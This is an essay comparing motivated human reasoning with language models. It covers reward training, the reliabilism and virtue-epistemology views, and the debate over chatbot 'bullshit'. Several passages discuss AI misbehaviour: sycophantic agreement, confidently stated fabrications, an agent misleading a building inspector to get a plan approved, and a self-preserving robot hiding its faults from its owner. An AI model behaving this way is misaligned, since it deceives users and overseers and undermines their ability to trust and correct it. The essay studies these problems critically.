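# Truth without a personal stake: how AI systems and motivated humans get things right and wrong

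## The question and the ideas it rests on

Motivated reasoning occurs when a wish, or some other goal besides getting the answer right, steers a person toward a particular conclusion. A smoker may find flaws in every study of smoking, and a voter may forgive in one party what she condemns in another. Psychologists usually trace this habit to something the person stands to gain or lose. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may have nothing of their own to gain or lose. If so, can they still reliably get things right, correct themselves, persist with a hard problem and turn down an easy answer?

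Suppose a scientist has published an argument that a chemical in drinking water causes a disease, and a colleague shows her that she counted one group of patients twice. If she admits the mistake, she may lose the paper, the grant that depends on it and some of her standing, and she has to give up a claim she has defended for years. Now suppose a language model gave the same argument to a user, who points out the same mistake. The model has no grant or career, and although its maker might lose a customer, the model itself, as far as anyone can tell, loses nothing by admitting the mistake.

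An AI system loses nothing by conceding an objection. This looks like an advantage, because training in science does not cure people of wishful judgment. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people assess evidence, notes in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that researchers have found expert scientists, at least sometimes, judging evidence by whether they liked the conclusion it supported. But the AI system can concede just as easily when the user is wrong. A scientist who stands to lose something if an objection succeeds has a reason to check it as well as a reason to hope it fails.

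### Two kinds of stake

A reasoner has a personal stake when it stands to gain or lose something itself, depending on what is true or on what it believes or says. A patient waiting for a biopsy result has a stake in what is true. A man whose friends all belong to one church has a stake in what he believes, and a paid advocate has a stake in what they say.

The word "stake" covers two kinds of gain or loss: one that depends on which answer wins, and one that depends on being right, whatever the answer is. The difference matters because the first kind pulls a reasoner toward a particular conclusion, while the second pulls toward the correct one.

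The U.S. Supreme Court case *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) is a very clear example of a judge with a personal stake in which answer wins. During Prohibition, the mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people, tried liquor cases himself, without a jury. He was paid for his work as judge only when he convicted, by keeping the costs that the defendant had to pay, which were $12 in Tumey's case. Over about seven months, these fees brought him some $100 a month on top of his salary. The village treasury also took a share of every fine, and the mayor had told voters who opposed the court that he would keep it going only if the village needed the money.

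The Court held that this denied the defendant due process of law. Chief Justice Taft, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that $12 would never sway some mayors, but his test was whether the arrangement would tempt an average man in the judge's seat. The Court could therefore rule against the arrangement without proving that the money had influenced this verdict. Likewise, removing a stake eliminates one source of error but does not show that the next judgment will be right.

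A good judge is paid the same whoever wins, but she still has a stake in being right, since a higher court may reverse her and she would presumably hate to jail an innocent person. The mayor had rather little stake in being right. Under Ohio law, a higher court could reject his reading of the evidence only if the evidence supported it so poorly as to suggest a mistake, bias or wilful neglect of duty.

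"No stake" can therefore describe both the impartial judge and an indifferent juror who does not mind whether the verdict is correct and votes with whoever spoke last. Neither gains by a conviction or an acquittal, but only the judge has a reason to look hard at the evidence. A language model with no personal stake might resemble either of them.

Having a stake in which answer wins is not always bad for truth either. Federal courts in the United States require the person who brings a case to have a "personal stake in the outcome", though they forbid the judge to have one. Justia's *Substantial Interest* quotes the courts' explanation that real adversaries sharpen the issues on which a court has to rule. Two interested parties can serve the truth well if each has a motive to find the other's mistakes and somebody impartial decides between them.

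### How wishes get into reasoning

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of goals that correspond closely to the two stakes. The standard statement is Kunda's review of the experimental literature, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). A directional goal is the aim of reaching a particular conclusion, and an accuracy goal is the aim of reaching whichever conclusion is correct. A stake is a fact about someone's situation, while a goal is what she is trying to do, but having a stake tends to produce the corresponding goal. Experimenters rely on this when they give people an accuracy goal, typically by making the consequences of a wrong judgment more serious while taking care not to make any one conclusion more attractive.

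The method often works. In experiments that Kunda reviews, the psychologists Kruglanski and Freund led some subjects to expect that they would have to justify their judgments or make them public. Those subjects relied less on first impressions, on ethnic stereotypes when grading essays, and on the first number they saw when estimating probabilities. Philip Tetlock found that such a warning reduced bias if people heard it before they saw the evidence, but made no difference if they heard it after seeing the evidence and before answering. A stake in being right therefore seems to affect how people take in evidence.

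Wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better method, recognize it as better and can use it when they need it. In one experiment, subjects who expected to justify their predictions about a person thought harder than other subjects, but they gave more weight to irrelevant details about him and made worse predictions.

People with a directional goal want to reach a particular conclusion. They cannot simply decide to believe it, and on Kunda's account they don't try to. They try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and draw the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias enters when they search for evidence and arguments. A student who hopes to do well at university remembers more past successes than failures, and perhaps works out a theory on which her particular temperament suits academic life. Each memory may be genuine and each step of the theory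 sensible. But she doesn't notice that she has drawn on only part of what she knows, and that with a different hope she might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from two other psychologists. The need for a justification also limits the bias, because people do accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong enough.

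It is less certain how the wish biases the search. Kunda suggests that it may only determine which question people ask. A person who would like to be outgoing asks herself "Am I extraverted?" and then looks for instances that fit, as people ordinarily do when testing a hypothesis, even one they have no wish to confirm. In one experiment, people asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves, and rated themselves as more extraverted, than people asked whether they were introverted. Asking people to consider the opposite result reduces this one-sided searching much more than telling them to be objective, which does little. Kunda leaves open whether motivation has other effects, such as making people ask one convenient question after another until they get an answer they like.

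If wishes bias reasoning mainly by determining which question a person asks, then a reasoner without wishes is less protected from bias than it seems, because someone else can choose the question. A user who asks a chatbot "Is my business plan sound?" has already framed the question around the answer she hopes for. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model then searches for evidence one-sidedly, as people do.

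Thirty-five years later, the outline of this account still stands, but many of its details remain unsettled. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the state of the research. Some psychologists put the two goals at opposite ends of one scale, so that the more someone wants a particular answer, the less they care about accuracy. Hutmacher and his co-authors think it more plausible that both goals can be strong at once. Kunda's example of a person who plays down the early signs of skin cancer fits this well, because he badly wants the mole to be harmless and his life depends on finding out whether it is. Researchers now usually keep the term "motivated reasoning" for cases in which the directional goal dominates, and the term has that meaning from here on.

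In their 2025 review, Hutmacher and colleagues also suggest that the most likely trigger for motivated reasoning is a threat to how a person sees herself. A coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee partly because drinking it is part of who she is. If such threats were the only trigger, a system with no self-image to protect would be at little risk of motivated reasoning. But the review also cites experiments in which people show similar biases in abstract learning tasks that have nothing to do with the self, and nobody yet knows whether those biases share a mechanism with motivated reasoning.

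It is harder to tell motivated reasoning apart from reasoning based on prior beliefs. People mostly already believe what they want to be true, so when a partisan dismisses an unwelcome study, she may be protecting a wish, or she may find the result implausible given everything else she believes. Critics raised this objection in the 1970s, and it has persisted. In 2024 Celniker and Ditto tried to separate the two. They asked people separately whether a policy worked and whether they supported it, then had them rate the methods of an invented study, some without knowing its results. Wishes and prior beliefs both contributed to the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues observe that even here, either the wish or the belief may have produced the other.

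This difficulty matters for any comparison with machines. If a language model's judgments are skewed in the same way as a partisan's, that alone does not show that the model wants anything. Some of the human judgments that look motivated may not be motivated either.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer and act. The network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes step by step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who has built several openly available models, describes the stages of training.

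In the first and usually the largest stage, the developers adjust the network to better predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The resulting model does little except continue text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a 2024 model from Meta. It completed the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a note about the Gregorian calendar. Learning to predict text teaches a network many facts, because facts help to predict what people write. But people also write falsehoods, and this stage trains the network to predict the likely next word whether or not the resulting statement is true.

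Next the developers use the same prediction method to train the network on well-made examples of questions with answers, until it answers instead of rambling. Then they train it with rewards. Two forms of this training matter most here.

Training on human approval, which engineers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people comparing answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score any answer by how much people would like it. They then have the language model generate many answers and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert stresses that the score is at best a proxy for what the developers want, and that optimizing for it too hard makes a model worse.

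Training on correct answers doesn't need raters. The model attempts problems whose results a program can check, such as a sum with a known solution or code that has to pass tests, and the check determines the reward. The Allen Institute for AI used a small round of this training, with roughly 10,000 prompts, for its Tülu 3 models in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon made the method much better known with R1. It now takes up a growing share of the computing power used to develop leading models. It works only for questions with checkable answers, which excludes most of what people argue about.

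In AI training, a reward is a number that steers the adjustments made to a system. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that learns. It can switch a heater on or off, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random. The learning procedure strengthens whatever came before a 1, and after many rounds the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold. Hardly anyone would say that the thermostat benefited from the reward. Philosophers disagree about whether the same is true of a system as complex as a language model, or whether reward there amounts to a stake.

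Whichever side is right, developers normally finish this training before they release the model, so a user who points out an error in a chat is not rewarding the model. She is seeing habits formed by earlier rewards. Those habits may well look like signs of a stake, and which stake they look like depends on the training. A check for correctness rewards any right answer, much as an experimenter does who makes errors matter more without favouring a conclusion. Approval rewards the answer that pleases people. That answer is often correct, since people tend to like correct answers when they can recognize them, but when they can't, approval rewards something other than correctness.

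### Three questions to keep apart

An observer who reads the model's reply in the opening example, "You're right, I counted those patients twice", might conclude that the model is accurate, honest with itself, or devoted to the truth. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Reliability is the tendency of a process to yield true answers across the range of cases it meets. This definition doesn't require a mind or motives, so even a kitchen scale can be reliable. But how reliable a process appears depends on which cases are included. A model that gives way to every objection will look excellent as long as users object only to real mistakes. To test its reliability, one also has to object when it is right.

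*Does an AI system have the dispositions that people call virtues?* An epistemic virtue is a stable disposition that helps a person or system reach the truth, such as self-correction, persistence or intellectual humility. A system could be reliable in some field without having any of these, simply because its training text covered the field well, but it would then lack a disposition to rely on when a question fell outside that field. A single admission of error is weak evidence of a disposition, because a stable one has to survive a change of topic, a pushy user or a long and tedious task. Some philosophers hold that a disposition counts as a virtue only if it also comes from the right motive.

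*Does it care about truth?* A system cares about truth if getting things right matters to it for its own sake. Behaviour is a poor guide to this, even in people. The scientist may own up because she values the truth, or because she expects the colleague to publish the error if she doesn't. To tell which, an onlooker would have to know how she acts when nobody could catch her. The model is even harder to judge, because raters tend to like a gracious admission, and training on their approval could produce one whether or not anything in the system valued the truth.

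## Arguments over whether reliability requires caring about truth

A person with good eyesight can tell that a bus is coming, and other people can rely on her report, whether or not she values truth. Some philosophers assess all thinking this way, by how dependably it yields true beliefs. Others hold that thinking well requires a motive, or that nothing can really judge unless something matters to it. If they are right, a language model with no personal stake may lack something important, even if its answers look good.

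### Eyesight and motives

Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" set out reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning pass this test, while guesswork, hasty generalization and wishful thinking fail it. On this view, wishful thinking is bad only because it so often produces false beliefs. Goldman imagined a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, and he offered more than one answer to whether wishful thinkers there would be justified.

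Ernest Sosa built a similar theory of virtue. An archer's shot may be skillful and hit the target, but she deserves full credit only if it hits because of her skill. Likewise, Sosa argues, a person knows something when her belief is true because of her competence. Good eyesight counts as a virtue because it is such a competence, even though seeing well doesn't require caring about truth.

Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply Goldman's view to machines in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They hold that an AI system can give justified answers without understanding truth or having intentions, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. They still ask for "epistemically virtuous behaviors" from such a system, but an observer can check behaviour without knowing the motive behind it.

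Reliabilism has a well-known difficulty with people who are reliable without knowing it. Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most readers feel that he shouldn't have trusted the thought. Someone using a new language model is in much the same position until somebody measures how often the model is right. The example suggests what caring about truth might have added, since a Norman who cared would presumably have tested his clairvoyance before relying on it, but it doesn't show that he needed to care in order to be reliable.

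Another difficulty is that the process behind any belief belongs to many types at once. When a model names a court case, it is answering a question, answering a legal question, and producing a citation without looking it up. Each type of process has its own success rate, and a process can be reliable over one range of cases but useless just outside it. Reliabilism alone does not determine which rate matters.

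*Dual Virtues for AI Systems?*, a short conference abstract, builds on this limitation. It contrasts dependable capacities, such as facial recognition or perfect pitch, with good habits of managing one's thinking, such as curiosity and humility. A thinker with only the capacities would take in information passively and do well only where those capacities happened to work, while one with only the habits would be hopelessly slow. The abstract concludes that a competent AI model needs both. But it mainly uses the habits to solve problems, investigate, and monitor the faster processes, and a system could perhaps do all of that without a motive, as a smoke alarm monitors a kitchen without one.

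Linda Zagzebski, the best-known defender of the view that motive is part of virtue, defines an intellectual virtue as a motivation to reach the truth combined with reliable success in reaching it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) retells her example of a judge who wants justice and follows an impeccable procedure, but convicts the wrong man because someone has fabricated the evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. She had a good motive and a good method, but she reached the correct result through luck rather than virtue.

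Zagzebski also argues that a true belief is no better merely because it came from a reliable process, just as a good espresso tastes no better because a reliable machine made it. Something else must make knowledge more valuable than true belief, and she thinks it is the thinker's motive. A café owner might reply that she values a reliable machine for the coffee it will make tomorrow. People who consult a chatbot are in a similar position, since they want to know whether its next answer will be right. So Zagzebski may be right that we should admire thinkers for their motives, but reliability could still be what makes a source worth trusting, as reliabilists hold.

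Fierro and colleagues show how hard it is to apply Zagzebski's view to a model. In their version, a language model knows something only if the claim is true, the model believes it, and truthfulness alone motivated the belief. They say that how to test this is an open question. They suggest, among other things, looking inside the network to distinguish the mechanism that recalls a fact from the one that guesses. That would be useful, but it would draw Goldman's distinction between dependable and undependable processes, not Zagzebski's.

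In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams distinguishes the virtue of accuracy, which means taking trouble to get one's beliefs right, from that of sincerity, which means saying what one believes. He imagines a simple society whose members pool what they know. A woman on a hill, for example, can see the river, and the people below depend on her report. Everyone benefits from the pool, but each member will sometimes gain by skipping the effort to be accurate or by misleading the others. If they valued truthfulness only when it benefited them, the pool would fail whenever someone stood to gain from carelessness or deceit. Williams concludes that for the pool to work, people have to treat truthfulness as good in itself.

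In this argument, caring about truth matters because it keeps people reliable when they are tempted. A system with no temptations might not need to care, just as a thermometer doesn't. But Williams also thought accuracy took effort, and a system can lack temptations and still not make that effort. If training has rewarded quick and plausible answers, a model may settle for one even though it gains nothing by doing so.

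A machine can also be accurate without being sincere. In *The Polite Liar*, a preprint about the effects of training on human approval, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right, so its confidence matches its record. But it states every answer as fact, so a user who believes every answer ends up with 15 false beliefs without any warning.

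### Whether a judge has to give a damn

John Haugeland went further than Zagzebski or Williams. In a 1979 essay on programs that process ordinary language, he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". To follow a story, a reader has to see why shame or loyalty matters to the characters, and Haugeland thought that only a being who cares about who it is could see that. In later work he extended the idea to science. A scientist whose two measurements conflict has to find a fault in one of them or in her own technique, and if she repeatedly finds none, she may have to give up the theory. Someone who was content with the contradiction would not be treating the measurements as claims about the world.

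In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith argues that modern AI lacks judgement. He distinguishes judgement, which requires a commitment to the world that a calculation is about, from reckoning, the skilled calculation at which computers excel. For example, a navigation program's map may still show a bridge that is gone. A driver with judgement brakes when she sees the gap, since she knows that the map matters only because there is a real river to cross. Smith doesn't rule out machines that judge, but he thinks that better reckoning will not produce them.

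Haugeland's early claim has turned out to be a poor prediction of performance. Language models now discuss the shame and loyalty of fictional characters fluently, and often perceptively. His defenders can reply that the models do not really understand what they discuss. That may be true, but the dispute is then no longer about whether their answers are good.

Haugeland's point about contradiction has held up better, because it describes an effect of caring. The scientist is bothered by a contradiction, so she goes back to check, and she keeps checking even when the work is dull and no one is watching. An engineer could try to build a system that looks for conflicts among its own claims and keeps working until it resolves them. If the system did this as persistently as a committed scientist, Haugeland could still deny that it judges, but he would no longer have this reason to expect worse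 results from it.

### Bullshit and chatbots

The sharpest version of the charge that chatbots do not care about truth draws on Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit", first published in 1986. Frankfurt thought the bullshitter was a greater enemy of truth than the liar because he pays no attention to it, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. What a bullshitter says may still be correct. Language Log's blog post about the debate, *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes Frankfurt's explanation that the bullshitter deceives people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

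Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, sets out four conditions for bullshitting that commentators find in the essay. The speaker doesn't care whether what she says is true or what her audience comes to believe, but she does intend them to think that she isn't bullshitting. The fourth condition is that bullshitting excludes lying. Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, but he wants them to think he is sincere.

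University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They dropped the requirement of an intention to deceive and defined "soft" bullshit as speech or text produced with indifference to its truth. "Hard" bullshit adds an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They were confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, and argued more tentatively that it may also produce the hard kind, because its makers designed it to seem like a normal conversation partner.

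Their case for soft bullshit covers two possibilities. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to say what is true, so it is indifferent to truth. If it has intentions, they must reflect its design, and its makers designed it to produce text that resembles human writing, whether or not it is true. They conclude that ChatGPT bullshits even when it is right, much as a bluffing student does when he guesses correctly.

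The first half of this argument would also apply to a pocket calculator, which has no intention of telling anyone the truth about 17 times 23, yet calling its answer bullshit would be absurd. Hicks, Humphries and Slater see a similar problem with rocks, and they answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, generates text that looks like assertion. But a calculator's display also looks like an assertion. The natural reply is that engineers designed the calculator to be right. In that case, the calculator differs from the chatbot in its design, and the lack of intentions, which they share, doesn't explain why only the chatbot's output would be bullshit.

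Fisher raises a different worry about the first half. A system without a mind may not be a speaker. If it isn't, it doesn't say anything, just as the wind doesn't say "shhh" when it blows through trees, so it cannot be indifferent to what it says. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning attitudes, as answering a request for facts with a claim that the system has not assessed as true or false. Plain next-word prediction fits this definition, but a system that checks its claims before releasing them does not.

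To show how a check might help, Fisher describes asking ChatGPT in October 2023 about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It described a misstep at a garden party in the summer of 1992 and laughing onlookers, though Fisher knew of no such event. A month later, it replied that there was no record of one. But Fisher notes that other users could still get false accounts from similar questions. The change may therefore have had nothing to do with checking. A clearer example of a check is the software that let ChatGPT pass a question to Wolfram|Alpha, a separate program that computes answers, such as the distance between two cities.

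Fisher's definition is an improvement, but it doesn't fully specify what counts as "assessed". Someone asked for the capital of France can say "Paris" without checking, and nobody would call that bullshit. Presumably they checked the answer when they learned it, from an atlas or a teacher who corrected them. If past assessment can count for a person, past training might count for a model, at least where that training rewarded correct answers. Fisher asks whether her definition should also cover people, but leaves the question open.

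The definition also separates bullshit from unreliability. Fisher points out that a system that consults a poor source no longer bullshits, even if the source is full of mistakes. By the same reasoning, a model that never checks could be right nearly every time and still be bullshitting. Users therefore can't infer from the label how often to expect a false answer.

The remaining claim is about the models' design, which has also changed the most since 2024. The Glasgow philosophers described ChatGPT mainly as a predictor of likely words. Developers were already training such models on human approval as well, and DeVilling bases the charge of bullshit on that training. He argues that the reward depends on the impression an answer makes on people, so truth "carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the training pushes the model toward it. He calls the result bullshit without a bullshitter.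 His argument is too strong even for training on approval, since people often recognize a wrong answer and mark it down. The charge fits training on correct answers even less well, because that training provides the reward for truth that he says is missing.

Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that the original case has implausible implications, drawing on theories of function. He uses Larry Wright's 1973 account, which says that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. For example, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. If developers keep one version of a model because it solves more problems correctly, then giving correct answers partly explains why that version exists. On this account, a chatbot may have the functions of sounding human and being right, and the two can conflict.

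Some of the dispute is over whether "bullshit" is a helpful word for what chatbots produce. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when it makes sense to call bullshit on a chatbot, and Routledge thinks doing so has been counterproductive in education. For a user deciding whether to believe an answer, it is more useful to know what the model's training rewarded and whether anything checked the result than to know whether the answer counts as bullshit.

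### The argument from having no ego

Others see an advantage where Frankfurt's followers see a defect. Tonetto (2025), in *AI as Ego-less Intelligence*, a self-published essay, presents language models as the first intelligence people have met that has no ego, by which he means no identity to protect. Tonetto does not lay his argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. People defend their errors because admitting them threatens their status, their place in a group and their sense of who they are.
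2. A language model has no self, reputation or status to defend.
3. So a language model's reasoning is free of the distortions that come from defending a self.
4. Reasoning that is free of those distortions tracks truth better than reasoning that has them.
5. So, other things being equal, a language model tracks truth better than a person does.

The claim about people (premise 1) is broadly sound, but psychologists still disagree about how much biased judgement comes from protecting the self and how much comes from prior beliefs or one-sided searches for evidence. Bias from these other sources would remain even without a self to protect.

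The claim that a model has no self to defend (premise 2) is plausible, but Tonetto's evidence for it is weak. He points out that a model accepts a correction at once, without resentment, but so would a model that gave in to every objection. Quick apologies also don't show how a model behaves after it has spent a long conversation building a case for one side.

Step 3 is ambiguous. If it means only that the model isn't protecting itself, it follows from premise 2. If it means that the model's answers won't show the pattern that self-protection causes in people, it doesn't follow, because the model learned to predict text written by people with egos and may reproduce the pattern even with nothing to protect. Whether models do this has to be tested by experiment.

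The main difficulty is premise 4, which assumes that removing the ego loses nothing useful and lets in nothing harmful. Tonetto himself gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. He grants that ego drives people to achieve and to master a subject. He also describes sycophancy, in which models agree with false claims, and blames it on training that rewards people's satisfaction. Because a model pursues whatever objective its makers give it, he suggests that it might have to act as though it had a stake in truth and resist error on principle.

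A narrower version of the argument is stronger. If two reasoners are equally able and equally determined to get the right answer, but only one has something to lose if a particular answer is right, the other should do at least as well. This is the reasoning behind paying judges the same salary whatever they decide, and it is hard to fault. But it assumes that both reasoners already have an accuracy goal, or something with the same effect, and a reasoner does not gain an accuracy goal just by having no ego.

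### The case for commitment

In Burns (2025), *AI Isn't Biased Enough*, an essay in *The Hedgehog Review*, Nick Burns comes close to turning Tonetto's argument upside down. He admits that fixed ideas cause many failures of reason, but he thinks that people also accomplish things through them. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. Intellectual exchange is productive when people defend different positions tenaciously.
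2. People are tenacious because they have commitments, which they form in the course of their lives and rely on for comfort.
3. A chatbot has no life, so it has no commitments, and its position shifts with whatever a user types.
4. So a chatbot cannot be a real partner in intellectual exchange.

Courts rely on tenacity being useful (premise 1), but they also have a judge. When two stubborn people argue without a judge, each may leave with only better arguments for what they already thought.

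On premise 2, commitment is not the only source of tenacity. A lawyer can defend a client she dislikes, and a student can argue well for a side assigned by coin toss. Burns could answer that they stop when the job is over, whereas a scholar may pursue an unpopular theory for thirty years. An assigned position may be enough for a short argument, but a long inquiry needs something to keep it going, and in people that is usually commitment.

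Burns supports his claim about chatbots (premise 3) with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which could rant to one user while giving another a bland summary of a film. The example shows that the same model can produce very different text in separate conversations, but not how firmly a model will hold a position within one conversation when it has good evidence and the user pushes back. Burns notes that a chatbot will "sort of" act more stubborn if a user tells it to. How far training can improve on this is an open question, and a model that was merely stubborn would be no use either, because a good opponent resists bad arguments but gives way to good ones.

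Burns also observes that a human sycophant chooses to flatter and keeps his own opinions, which may surface when his patience runs out or his interests change. Burns thinks there is nobody behind a chatbot's flattery. If he is right, correcting that flattery is entirely up to the people who build and use the system.

Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do* reaches a related conclusion by way of John Stuart Mill. The institute, which funds people building AI, recalls that in 1867 Mill proposed replacing "man" with "person" in a bill on voting rights. He lost, but his opponents had to defend their views in public, where others could examine them. The essay's argument has four steps:

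1. People make mistakes, and they are bad at finding the mistakes in their own reasoning.
2. They find and correct such mistakes by facing others who disagree with them.
3. So seeking truth is something each person has to do for herself, in the company of critics.
4. An AI system that hands her an answer, even a correct one, has not sought the truth.

Premise 1, about people's blind spots, agrees with Kunda's account of how people gather reasons for what they want to believe. Premise 2, about correction, holds often enough, though the essay concedes that criticism can leave a false belief better defended and that some false beliefs last for centuries.

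Whether the conclusion follows from this depends on what "seeking truth" means. If it means testing one's own convictions, then an AI system cannot do it for someone else, but neither can a friend or an encyclopedia. But the Cosmos Institute also mentions other meanings, including creating and testing hypotheses. A system that proposes a mathematical result, finds a gap in its own proof and repairs it is doing something very like that. The essay gives a good reason to keep arguing with one another when machines can supply answers, but it does not show that machines cannot correct themselves.

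In Mill's account, a group can correct its errors even if its members argue from poor motives. One may want fame and another revenge, but the group may still reach the truth because each attacks the weak points in the other's argument. A model with no motive at all could in principle contribute to such a group. However, the Cosmos Institute observes that understanding often comes from facing someone who strongly believes you are wrong. A user who knows that a chatbot would readily argue the other side might take its objections less seriously.

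### What would count as a stake for a machine

All these arguments rely on the premise that language models have nothing to gain or lose. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a gain or loss for a machine. The most common candidates are felt welfare, a goal the system acts to protect, and reward during training.

Felt welfare is the clearest example of a personal stake. If a model suffered when a user showed it to be wrong, it would have a stake in what it said, just as a person does. There is no agreed test for whether any AI system feels anything, and a model's own reports are poor evidence because it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. Feelings alone would also not be enough to bias a model's reasoning, since a model that felt content whatever it answered would have no stake in the answer.

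A goal can influence a system's answers even if the system feels nothing. Suppose a software agent is told to get a building plan approved. It will meet its goal more easily if the inspector believes that the beams are strong enough, so it has a directional goal in what it tells him. Whether the agent itself benefits from the approval depends on one's theory of welfare. Some philosophers hold that a being's life goes well when it gets what it wants, and they might count the agent's goal as a want. Philosophers who tie welfare to feeling would say that an agent that feels nothing doesn't benefit. The inspector doesn't need to settle this question, because the goal puts pressure on the agent's report either way.

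The example also shows that a directional goal does not require a personal stake. In people the two usually go together, but a user can give a machine the goal with a one-sentence instruction. Having no stake therefore gives a machine less protection than the argument from having no ego suggests.

Reward during training is the hardest case to classify. Natural selection produced animals that feel hunger and pain, which matter to them even though they know nothing about evolutionary fitness. Selection explains how animals came to have a stake, but the stake itself lies in the hunger and pain. Likewise, reward might leave a model with a goal it acts to protect, or conceivably even a feeling, and either would be a candidate for a stake. The reward itself has normally stopped by the time a user asks a question, so the model receives no more of it for one answer than for another.

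During training, the reward does depend on the model's output. Even then, the model gains only if one set of parameters is better for it than another, which again requires feelings or wants. It therefore seems best to treat reward as the cause of a model's habits, not as a stake. Reward still matters, because a habit of pleasing people can spoil an answer as thoroughly as a wish to please them.

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, proposed in 2019 that engineers should make machines more capable by making them vulnerable, so that they have a real stake in surviving. Living things have to keep their temperature, energy and chemistry within narrow limits or die, and Damasio has long argued that feelings evolved to help them do this. He and Man suggested building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect damage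 to its body and would have to act to preserve itself. They argued that such a machine might develop something like feelings, and that information might come to mean something to it, because its survival would depend on what it did.

The proposal answers Haugeland more directly than any improvement in calculation could, since the robot would have something to give a damn about. But it would care about its own survival, and truth does not always help it survive. A robot at the edge of a cliff needs to know exactly where the edge is. The same robot might do better if its owner overestimated its usefulness or never learned of a fault that would lead him to scrap it. Humans already have vulnerable bodies and strong feelings about them, and psychologists discovered motivated reasoning in humans. Giving a machine something to lose would give it a reason to examine some questions more carefully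 and bias its answers to others.

### What argument cannot settle

Several of these disputes depend on empirical questions that definitions can't answer. Williams assumes that caring about truth keeps people honest under temptation. That may be right, but people who care a great deal may instead become better at defending what they believe. Burns assumes that commitment produces worthwhile effort, but researchers would have to measure how much of that effort goes into finding mistakes and how much into excusing them.

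Eyesight can be reliable without a motive because light reaches the eye in much the same way every day. A language model has to handle hostile users, leading questions and problems unlike any in its training, and a process that works well in calm conditions may or may not stay reliable in these. Philosophers can say that a substitute for caring about truth would have to check, persist, admit ignorance and give way only to good reasons, but it takes empirical evidence to show whether training has produced one.

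Experiments may never settle whether anything matters to a language model, because training might also produce every behaviour that caring would. With people, an experimenter can at least offer money for a right answer, or threaten something they value, and see whether their judgement gets better or worse.

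## Experiments on people with something to gain or lose

A father may think his daughter gave the best performance in the school play because she is his daughter. He may also think a coin is due for tails after five heads, even with no money on the toss. Psychologists call the first error a motivated bias and the second an unmotivated, or purely cognitive, bias. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, trace motivated biases to ego, ideology or a stake in the outcome. A reasoner with nothing to gain or lose might avoid motivated biases and still misjudge the coin, so it matters how much human error is motivated.

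Observing people in ordinary life rarely shows whether having a stake affects their judgment, because people choose their sides. A lawyer who expects her client to win may have taken the case because it was strong. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning sides at random.

### The motorcycle case

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues paired students of law and public policy and gave both students in each pair the same 27 pages of material from a real Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. A Texas judge who had read the same file had decided that the driver should pay $30,560, but the students didn't learn this until the end.

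Before bargaining, each student wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement, and guessed the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a one-dollar bonus. The pair then had thirty minutes to settle. Every five minutes, both made an offer at the same time. If the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint, and if not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied. Each $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar to the students.

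The students had good reason to guess honestly. Landeo (2014) points out in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* that they knew the other side wouldn't see their guesses, so a high guess couldn't help them bargain. The judge had also already made the decision, so hoping couldn't change it.

Some pairs learned their sides before they read the file. The others read it, made both judgments, and learned their sides only when they were about to bargain. When pairs knew their sides from the start, the motorcyclist's guess was on average $18,555 higher than the driver's, and 72% of the pairs settled. When pairs learned their sides late, the gap was $6,936, small enough to be due to chance, and 94% settled.

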